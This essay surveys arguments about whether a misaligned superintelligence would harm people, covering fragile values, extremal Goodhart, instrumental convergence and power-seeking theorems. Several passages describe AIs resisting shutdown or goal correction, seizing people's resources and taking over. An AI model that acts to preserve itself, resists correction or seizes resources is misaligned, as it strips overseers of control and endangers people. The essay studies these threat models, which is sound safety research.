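An empty world contains no suffering, so it perfectly satisfies the goal of minimizing human suffering, while any world with people in it probably falls a little short. An agent with this goal therefore has a reason to get rid of people. Gyges notes that many values concerning humans are bad for humans, and gives the example of negative utilitarianism, which in its simplest form is the view that only reducing suffering matters. This limits Gyges's own argument that AI systems pick up human concerns from human data. They may well do so, but a goal that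 is entirely about people can still be easiest to satisfy without them.

The goal "everyone lives a life they would endorse" has a similar gap, because a world with no people satisfies it. Specifying a number of people closes that gap, but the agent could still drug or retrain them until they endorse whatever they have, which may be less work than improving their lives. The goal must therefore also specify whose judgement counts and how they came to hold it. Each repair makes the goal longer, and Yudkowsky thinks a complete version would be very long.

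### A list without a simple core

When people first hear about the problem of building a benevolent superintelligence, they often propose a simple design they think would be enough, as Yudkowsky writes in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of his paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He thinks the problem is solvable but has no simple solution. He advises having the AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

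Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates the difficulty with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to Arbital, nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code, because many of the items have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. For example, counting the grains of sand on a beach produces true beliefs, but not the kind of knowledge Frankena had in mind.

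Prediction, by contrast, seems to have a simple core. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses and revises them with new evidence can in principle use the same method to learn about snakes and stars. If value had a core like that, a short goal might generate everything on Frankena's list. Arbital concedes that nobody can definitely rule this out without settling some questions in metaethics.

A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion thread under one of Yudkowsky's essays, suggests that the complexity of human values may be superficial. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. If its programmers had lost that function, they could have built a replacement just by aiming to win at chess. Human values might likewise be means to some simpler aim. Another commenter replies by imagining a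 Deep Blue with emotions that enjoys carrying out those 8,000 parts whether or not it wins, so the parts themselves are its aim. This seems closer to the human case. Evolution shaped our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but someone who loves music and has no children isn't making a mistake.

### Losing one component

A goal can be complicated without being fragile, just as a recipe with forty ingredients usually survives the loss of one. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the further claim that human value has several components whose loss would ruin the future, although he says that not every component is like this. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not actual discoveries, and live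 in a permanent simulation. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible.)

The example of boredom may sound contrived, but a simple calculation leads to it. Suppose an agent has a million days, and each activity it could try has a random value between 0 and 1 per day. The agent tries $n$ activities for a day each, then repeats the best one for the rest of the time. The best of $n$ has an expected value of $n/(n+1)$, so the expected total is

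$$\frac{n}{2} + (1{,}000{,}000 - n)\,\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is largest when $n$ is about 1,413. The agent explores for less than four years and then does the same thing every day for more than 2,700 years. An agent that explores only in order to find something better will eventually stop, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilization whose members pursue pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks no such civilization will appear unless some agent's values favour it. In the comments, he rated the chance of having something like human boredom as "medium" for an evolved alien species and "low" for a paperclip maximizer.

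*In Praise of Boredom* puts boredom, sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities. It argues that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that if an alien species independently evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". This standard is less demanding than detailed inheritance of human values, since the aliens could lack much of what Frankena listed. It still can't be described briefly, because even boredom has to apply to some things and not to others, such as breathing.

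How bad a ruined future seems also depends on what it is compared with. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures a future on a scale from extinction to "eutopia", a near-ideal future. It examines the view that most futures fall far short of eutopia, even ones that seem wonderful. If that view is correct, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms.

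Suppose that billions of people thrive on Earth while an AI turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. That future might have almost no value compared with what the galaxy could have been, yet people exist and do well in it. Premise 2 of the argument, that few possible goals require human welfare, uses the lower standard of people existing and doing well. So even if value is fragile on the scale of galaxies, and very few goals would achieve most of what is possible, goals that leave people living well could be more common.

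### How similar goals come apart

Each example in *Value is Fragile* completely leaves out something people value. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to show that a slightly wrong goal would also be disastrous. The usual argument is that two goals can match on ordinary outcomes but differ on the extreme ones that only strong optimization reaches.

The philosopher Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken far enough, utilitarianism might have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us sing praises forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

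In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether there is a formal argument for this kind of fragility. The closest he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A slightly wrong utility function correlates with the right one within a limited range of options.
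2. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where the correlation breaks down.
3. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible score on the wrong function then tells us nothing about its score on the right one.
4. We should therefore expect the outcome to be about as good as a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless to us.

Carlsmith does not consider this conclusive, and says someone needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent chooses among a million options whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best option has a value of about 4.9. The agent can't see the true values, so it picks the option with the highest score, which is the true value plus an independent error.

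If the errors follow the same bell curve as the true values, the scores are very noisy. Even so, the agent's choice has an expected true value of about 3.4, or 71% of the best available.

Now suppose the errors are usually tiny but occasionally enormous. The probability that an error exceeds $x$ is $0.01/x$, for any $x$ of at least 0.01. Half the errors are below 0.02, and only one in a hundred is above 1. An agent with ten options will usually choose well. Among a million options, however, the largest error is typically around 10,000, and the next largest is typically thousands smaller. The true values lie roughly between -5 and 5, so they have almost no effect on which option the agent chooses. Its choice has an expected true value of about 0, the same as a random choice.

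A goal that is moderately wrong about everything can therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right. The danger depends on whether the agent can find options that its goal and the intended goal rate very differently. An agent that maximizes smiles probably can, since a planet has room for a huge number of tiny smiling faces. For most pairs of similar goals, nobody has worked this out. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* calls for a formal understanding of the problem, and describes as especially worrying the practice of aligning today's AIs with one-time techniques and then deploying them without further correction.

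### Whether the argument also condemns people

As stated, the argument from extremal Goodhart sets no minimum on how much two goals must differ. Carlsmith points out that it should then apply between humans too. Yudkowsky treats endlessly repeated bliss and simulated achievements as ruined futures, but some of Carlsmith's friends endorse them. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, resemble negative utilitarians in nearly every way, including how they think and which blogs they read. Yet given total power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty one. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions over slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, with each faction regarding the others' ideal universe as a waste.

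Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should trust only their present selves, because reading a book or feeling ill might slightly change their values by tomorrow.

One reply is that humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, and would agree on enough if they all reflected carefully. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also finds that some explanations of why AIs would go wrong apply to humans too. Soares expects the first AI minds to be tangles whose final behaviour depends on how they resolve their conflicts. Human minds are also tangled. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at a utility function that is right in familiar cases and wrong elsewhere. Reality doesn't correct human values either.

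Carlsmith thinks that very many humans with that much power would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, so he does not accept the bleak conclusion. If he is right, something keeps small differences between people from being ruinous, and finding out what it is would help us judge how much similar differences matter in an AI.

He also argues that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent in complete control of the future. People have never had exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from gaining that much control. But dividing power among many AIs would not be enough. If one maximizes staples and another thumbtacks, people may do no better than under a single paperclip maximizer.

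### Being an AI's favourite thing

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related claim about humans and AI: "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." Gyges quotes this sentence in discussing the book's suggestion that an AI that didn't kill everyone might change us as drastically as people changed wolves by turning them into dogs. Gyges objects that this is another counting argument, and that the large number of bad possibilities is a fundamental problem only if developers pick an AI's objectives at random.

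The objection misses part of the claim. The sentence is about the things an AI could create, not the goals it could have. An agent with one fixed goal doesn't sample those things at random but looks for whatever satisfies its goal best. The question is whether that would be us, and it is worth asking about goals that do concern people:

- An AI wants approving messages from its users. A machine that sends such messages costs less than a person and never sleeps, so people are not its favourite things.
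- An AI wants satisfying conversations with human beings. It needs people, but talkative people who are easy to please would suit it better than we do. It might breed them, much as people bred dogs.
- An AI wants the people who are alive now to live as they see fit. Nothing it could create would be a substitute, because its goal refers to particular individuals. Parents know that a more talented child is possible, but they don't want to exchange theirs.

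The claim is convincing for goals about a kind of thing, even when that kind is humans, but it fails for goals about particular people. We can't tell which sort of goal an AI will have by counting everything it could create. If returns diminish quickly enough, an agent that values people at all will also devote some resources to them, even if it values other things more.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes one of the book's central arguments. He wants to make AIs safe by controlling their motivations and options well enough for people to use their labour. That is easier than building an AI whose ideal world is also good for us. An AI could prefer a world without people and still be safe to work with, as long as it never acted to bring that world about. Whether it likes people more than anything else matters most if it gains enough power to get whatever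 it wants.

### Missing parts and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that small differences in values may be harmless. She observes that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of human values entirely, whereas an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get them slightly wrong. For example, a face looks terrible without a nose, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave it out.

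A calculation shows how different these two errors can be. Suppose that value has ten components, that $x_i$ is the share of an agent's effort that goes to component $i$, and that the total value is

$$V = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}.$$

An agent does best by spending 10% of its effort on each component. If it ignores one component and divides its effort among the other nine, the product is zero and all value is lost. If it spends 5% on one component and about 10.6% on each of the others, it still achieves 98% of the best possible value.

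In this model, Yudkowsky's claim about missing components and Grace's claim about small errors both hold. But a missing component isn't always disastrous, because if value is instead the sum of the square roots of the ten shares, ignoring one component reduces it by only about 5%. The model has no options that trigger enormous errors, though, and those errors are what make extremal Goodhart dangerous.

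It is also unclear what counts as a small error. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall rapidly. That is plausible for a compact computer program, since changing a single byte can easily break it. But changing all of a neural network's parameters by a tiny amount normally has little effect on what it does, so an error of that sort might change an AI's goal only slightly.

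Grace adds that people's values would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection. If so, "human values" describes a region of possible values rather than a single point. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than having other humans decide the future.

Critics of the comparison with faces reply that an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer looks for the highest score. The picture that a face-detecting network scores highest may look nothing like a face. Grace's defenders answer that nobody generates faces by searching for the highest score, and that a generator's most typical output looks normal. The two sides disagree, in effect, about whether a capable AI will do what a decent person typically does, or will search for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of a good outcome.

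People notice at once when a face looks wrong, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan would lead to a good future. An AI that learns from their judgements about futures will also learn their mistakes.

### Knowing what people value and wanting it

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that large language models have already solved part of the problem. Earlier writers on alignment, as he reads them, expected it to be hard to build anything that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Language models now do this reasonably well in ordinary cases. For example, a model can identify what is wrong with emptying a hospital's cancer ward by killing the patients, without being given a definition of welfare.

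The complexity of human values is no great obstacle to learning them, either. Suppose a full description takes a billion bits, a thousand times the figure used earlier to compare human welfare with paperclips. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 trillion bits, or 1,600 times as much.

Barnett's point is that developers could now use a language model to specify a goal. Instead of writing down everything on Frankena's list, they could build an AI to pursue outcomes that the language model judges to be good. The standard reply is that knowing what people value differs from wanting it, just as a professor of ethics may have no desire to behave well. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, because he doesn't claim that a model that judges well must also care.

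The developers would still have to get the AI to adopt that goal. A powerful enough AI might also look for outcomes that fool the judge, like the pictures that score highest as faces. A judge that is reliable in ordinary cases may fail in the cases this search finds.

Barnett's point does not affect premise 2 either, but it matters for whether developers can get the goal they want. In the thread under *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky compared his opponents to someone who hopes to win with a random lottery ticket, and summed up their problem as "big space, small target, poor aim". A language model that judges outcomes well could improve developers' aim without making the target bigger.

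## How a goal that leaves people out can harm them

The gravel machine digs on the town's plot because there is gravel there, not out of hostility to the families who might have lived on it. Since an agent can be indifferent to people without being hostile to them, premise 3, that a powerful agent pursuing a goal that leaves people out would harm them, needs an argument. The usual argument is that the agent would have a use for the things people need to live.

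### Different goals, the same means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly any advanced AI would protect itself, guard its goals and gather resources unless its designers prevented this. A chess-playing robot, one of his examples, can't win games while it is switched off, and it plays better with more computers. Even the modest goal of winning at chess therefore gives it reasons to resist its owners and take more resources.

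**Instrumental convergence** is Bostrom's name for the general claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People feel no such urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of almost everything else they want.

His list of common means includes greater intelligence and better technology, but he allows exceptions. Software that can copy itself doesn't need to protect a particular computer. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain, and a young sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to live on. Resources may be too hard to reach, or rivals may already own them.

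Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would rarely find that resources take more effort to acquire than they are worth. Once it has built one space probe that can copy itself, it can acquire more resources with almost no further effort. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for that planet and computers to plan how to use it.

Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may have limited predictive value. The claim also covers only what an agent has reason to acquire, not how it would acquire it. An agent that wants energy might produce it in a desert, buy it, or take it from people.

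### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave people's part of the universe alone. It works as follows:

1. The universe consists of $n$ regions, and people live in one of them. Each region is in some state.
2. The agent has a stock of resources. At each step it divides them among the regions and chooses an action in each. More resources in a region can make more actions available there.
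3. An action may change the state of its region. It may also use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then use in any region.
4. The agent judges a plan by the final state $s_i$ of each region $i$. It chooses the plan with the highest total score, $U = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$.

The agent is indifferent to the people's region if its goal gives every state of that region the same score. It then has no reason to go there for the region's own sake, but it may go there to get something it can use elsewhere.

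Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent puts into it and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they collect more energy than they take to make. Let $A$ be the best total the agent can achieve in the other regions if it takes nothing from the people's region. Let $B$ be a total it could achieve with resources from a cheap lunch in the people's region, using only tools that the rest of its plan can spare. If $B > A$, every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region.

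This also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the people's region. If its scores for the best and worst states of that region differ by at most $\Delta$, every optimal plan takes resources from there whenever

$$B - A > \Delta.$$

The proof compares the two plans' total scores. A plan that takes nothing scores at most $A$ elsewhere, plus at most the highest score for the people's region. The other plan scores $B$ elsewhere, plus at least the lowest score for the people's region. The second total is larger if $B - A$ is greater than $\Delta$.

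The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as a single mine. To show how an agent might take everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe of bits. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a useless X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

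Suppose the agent's own region is 0000 and the people's region is 1011, which is how they like it. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it ends with XX11, a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it ends with 1111, a score of 4, and the people are left with XXXX.

Caring about the region doesn't necessarily protect it. Suppose each 1 in the people's region is worth 2 to the agent, and each 1 in its own region is still worth 1. The agent's best plan is now to burn one of its own bits and use the energy to change the people's region from 1011 to 1111, which isn't an improvement by the people's standard.

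### What would make the result fail

The theorem doesn't apply, and people may be left alone, in several situations:

- The agent can't use what people have. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, a post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, describes a universe split in two, with the people in one half and the AI's business entirely in the other. An AI there has no instrumental reason to seek power over them, even if its goal is a bad one.
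- Taking the resources costs more than they are worth, perhaps because people fight back. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that deterrence helps to keep the peace between states, but it requires some balance of power, which people might not have with a superintelligence.
- The agent already has everything it can use, so $B = A$.
- The agent cares about the people's region by more than it would gain, so $\Delta$ is larger than $B - A$.

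The model also idealizes its agent, which knows the consequences of every plan, stands outside the universe it acts on, and always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a real system might never discover the plan that strips a region of resources, and that their model doesn't show when such a system would start acting this way. They are confident only that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximizes utility would strip the region if it could work out how.

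They think it is implausible that Earth would not be worth the trouble. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it contains about $10^8$ joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Over Earth's land area of $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, that comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second, so it is very little to an agent that can capture the Sun's whole output. But the agent can take Earth's energy as well as the Sun's, as long as stripping Earth yields more than it uses up.

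Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an AI could kill people without touching them, for example by enclosing the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze Earth. The AI might also want to stop people who had built one superintelligence from building another that could become its rival. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That seems right for an AI that is already secure, but probably not for one that has barely won.

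### What an objective leaves out

Competition for resources is an example of a wider problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in 2014. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a navigation program that minimizes travel time and ignores noise will send lorries down a quiet street at night if that saves each one four seconds. Its objective doesn't reward noise, but it gives no weight to avoiding it, so the program would choose the noisier route to save even one second.

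In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that people value and want more of. A machine maximizes a proxy goal, which stands in for what people really want but covers only some of the attributes. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the limit is reached, more of one means less of another. They prove that if the machine keeps improving its score until it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

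Suppose a town has 10 units of river water to divide among crops, a factory and drinking. The town's score is $\ln c + \ln f + \ln d$, where $c$, $f$ and $d$ are the units for each use. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit for a use adds less than the one before, and leaving any use with no water is disastrous. The machine's score is only $\ln c + \ln f$, because nobody thought to include drinking. The table shows what happens as the machine improves its score.

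| Crops | Factory | Drinking | Machine's score | Town's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 3.18 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 | Minus infinity |

At first the machine helps the town, because the town had more drinking water than it needed, so anyone judging the machine by its early results would have been pleased with it. The town's score peaks when each use gets 3⅓ units and then falls, but the machine's score keeps rising. Taking the last fifth of a unit of drinking water raises the machine's score by only 0.04 and ruins the town.

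The damage depends on how the parts combine, as with the ten components of value earlier. If the town's score used square roots instead of logarithms, the town would lose only 18% of the best possible score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore separately prove conditions under which the total value to people can fall without limit.

They also suggest two remedies. The proxy could refer to every attribute, for instance by telling the machine to maintain the present levels of those it isn't meant to improve. Or people could update the proxy as they go. If the town's officials had stopped the machine at 4 units of drinking water and added drinking to its goal, it would have done no harm. But an agent with a strong reason to preserve its goal might not let them change it.

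The theorem assumes that the attributes compete. If the factory's workers had to drink from the same supply, the machine would leave them some water because the factory needs them, but it might leave none for the children.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent with the seemingly harmless goal of making 32 paperclips could want unlimited resources, even though the paperclips need only a short length of wire. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it made exactly 32 and that they all meet the specification. If it maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it will keep using more resources to check.

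This depends on the agent losing no utility when it checks. Suppose achieving the goal gives the agent a utility of 1, the agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second 0.0009, and so on. If the goal also subtracts a millionth for each check, the agent will stop after four, because the fifth would add only 0.0000009. A small penalty for using resources is therefore enough to stop this agent, at least if the penalty covers all the resources it uses and the agent can't avoid it by having another machine do the work.

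The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents might "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that one sure way to get a good enough result is to build a powerful agent that pursues it without restraint. The design does allow that plan, which is a flaw, but a satisficer wouldn't necessarily choose it. Its choice depends on which plans it considers first, just as someone who will eat at any restaurant for less than £20 usually goes to the nearest one.

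In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) gives a better argument for expecting at least some unlimited goals. He supposes that training gives an AI a messy goal with a hundred pieces. If the AI can always satisfy even one piece slightly better with more energy, it will satisfy the other 99 and spend everything else on that one. If each piece independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended in this way, the chance of having at least one open-ended piece would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

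Yudkowsky also expects developers to select against easygoing AIs. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, it would call that AI a failure and build another. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has no emotions but fights for every pawn because that is part of searching for a win. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but that would take extra work.

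A limited goal can therefore make the theorem fail, and people know roughly what such a goal would look like. But every powerful AI would need one, including any that the first AI builds.

### People as workers and trading partners

An AI that doesn't care about people still has a reason to keep them alive if they are useful to it. Some critics of Omohundro argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. In the model of regions, this is true only while trade is the best way to get resources from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent much stronger than humanity to have better options than trade.

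David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think that the strong gain from trading with the weak. In Yudkowsky's example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour. If each concentrates on what it is relatively better at and they trade, the faster country gets the same food with 25 hours of labour instead of 26, and the slower one with 45 instead of 50.

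Yudkowsky replies that this calculation assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but it didn't always pay to feed them. Likewise, an AI gains by keeping people alive only if they can do more for it with their land and sunlight than it could do with the same resources.

The economist Thompson (2026) makes the fullest case on the other side in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft without spending too much, it will buy the zinc. If they can't, it may still hold back from taking everything, because people who lose everything have no incentive to produce more.

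Suppose the AI can take everything this year, which is worth $S$, and then only $s$ in each later year. Alternatively, it can tax people moderately and get $T$ every year. Let $\delta$ be the value it places today on one unit of income next year. Taxing is the better choice if

$$\delta (S - s) \ge S - T.$$

For example, let $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 5$. Taxing is then better than theft if $\delta$ is at least $70/95$, or about 0.74. An AI with $\delta = 0.9$ values a permanent tax at 300 and theft at 145. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire.

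He finds two more things that can protect people. If several equally strong AIs compete, people can move to the one that takes the least. If an AI has only one opportunity to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. In his model, the AI takes everything only if it is impatient and people can't punish it or leave.

All of this assumes that the AI gets less after driving people out than it would by taxing them. That is reasonable if it wants what people produce, but not if it wants the land they occupy. Suppose the AI replaces the people with machines that bring in 50 a year. With $s = 50$, the condition becomes $\delta \ge 70/50 = 1.4$, which is impossible because $\delta$ can't exceed 1. Even the most patient AI would then take everything. Patience would make taking everything more attractive, because a patient AI gives more weight to the future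 income from its machines.

Thompson's model therefore applies while people can still produce something that an AI couldn't produce more efficiently with the same resources. Nobody knows how long that period would last. During it, people would survive but might not do well. Thompson describes the AI as a "rational autocrat" and says that his reasoning applies equally to slavery, under which a patient owner would provide food and healthcare if doing so increased output.

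### One part in 2.2 billion

Others argue that an AI would leave people alone simply because they need so little. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers a very small part of the sky. With a radius of 6,370 km and a distance of 150 million km, its share of the Sun's output is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4 \pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.37 \times 10^6}{2 \times 1.5 \times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

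or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a hole for Earth and lose almost nothing.

Yudkowsky answers that "almost nothing" is still more than nothing. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to send the money to any particular stranger. In the model, $B - A$ is tiny but positive, and an indifferent agent has $\Delta = 0$, so any gain is enough.

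Commenters on the analogy mostly argued about whether people are like the stranger. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Another thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. A third replied that countless other causes would have an equal claim on an AI's money. That reply isn't entirely convincing, because humanity, unlike most conceivable causes, would have created the AI and would already be there when it took over.

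But these are reasons to think an AI might care about people, and Yudkowsky was answering those who think people would be safe even if it didn't. He is right on the narrower point that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect people from an agent with no concern for them at all.

### A small concern for people

If an AI has any concern for people, it matters that Earth needs only a tiny share of the Sun's output, about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, and the Sun's whole output is worth 1 to it. It will leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth if it values our survival at more than $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. If people needed a tenth of the Sun's output, the AI would have to care more than 200 million times as much.

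Paul Christiano's reply to Soares centres on this point. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them. The main drawback of sparing them would be a delay of perhaps a month, because the AI would have to industrialize slowly enough to avoid wrecking Earth's climate. Because the gain is so small, even a slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources.

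He thinks that some slight preference is likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on helping aliens or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Human preferences are messy, and an AI's may be too. This turns Yudkowsky's hundred pieces to Christiano's advantage. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of including some concern for the people who already exist, the chance of at least one would again be 99.4%. (The 5% is an invention in both cases, and the pieces of a real AI's goal would probably not be independent.)

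Soares gives two main replies. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on itself, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also thinks that an AI could easily care about something *like* people and replace us with a version it prefers. People who want to preserve nature might likewise redesign wild animals to end their suffering, and the animals might not recognize the result as preservation.

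The second reply is stronger because it doesn't require the concern to be rare. It raises the same problem as the toy universe, where the people's region went from 1011 to 1111. The earlier examples of goals about people showed that a concern protects us only if it is for the people who exist now and for what they themselves want.

An AI might also care about people, but too little to keep them alive. Another commenter imagines an AI that would pay one dollar for your survival. If it is already taking Earth apart, your air, food and shelter would have to be manufactured, which would cost far more than a dollar. Christiano's figures assume that the AI leaves Earth habitable, which takes far fewer resources, so this objection would apply only to an AI that cares too little to give up even that much.

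Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he considers pure indifference a less likely cause than three others. A weak AI might kill people to win control, an AI might have some other preference that conflicts with our survival, or powerful AIs might fight one another. In a war between AIs, the side that expands a few days faster could end up with most of the resources. Keeping Earth habitable might then require an AI to give up far more than a billionth of what it wants, and a slight concern for people would no longer be enough to save them.

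## What follows if goals are drawn at random

Suppose premise 4 is true and an AI's goal is drawn at random from the possible goals. Several researchers have tried to work out what such an agent would do, and a small example illustrates most of the idea.

A robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it switches itself off for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the library or the workshop and stay there forever. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four end states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best with probability 1/4, and the robot turns right with probability 3/4.

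The robot turns right because three of the four possible prizes are there, not because it has a special wish to survive. With $n$ rooms on the right, the probability that it turns right is $n/(n+1)$, so with 99 rooms it is 99%.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) generalized this result. It models an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. In this total, a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

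They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols,

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward of an optimal policy that starts in state $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for $s$ itself, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction converts the total back to the scale of a single reward. For the robot, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

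The theorems rely on swapping rewards between states, so they don't require the rewards to be independent or evenly spread. Suppose being off is worth 9 to the robot, the kitchen 5, the library 3 and the workshop 1, so the robot turns left. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, and being off is worth 9 in only six of them. Turner and his co-authors call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. One action is at least as good as another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is the better action in at least as many rearrangements as the other is.

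The proof for the robot matches each reward function that makes being off the best outcome with one that makes the kitchen best, by swapping the rewards for those two outcomes. After the swap, the robot turns right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many lead the robot to turn right as left.

The same argument works whenever a larger region of the world contains a copy of a smaller one. This means that one could swap the labels of states in pairs so that every path open to the agent in the smaller region is also open to it in the larger one. Turner and colleagues prove that the entrance to the larger region then has at least as much power as the entrance to the smaller one for most reward functions. Going to the larger region also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can't enter either region by another action. Both results hold for every value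 of $\gamma$. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves, and almost any other region contains a copy of that state.

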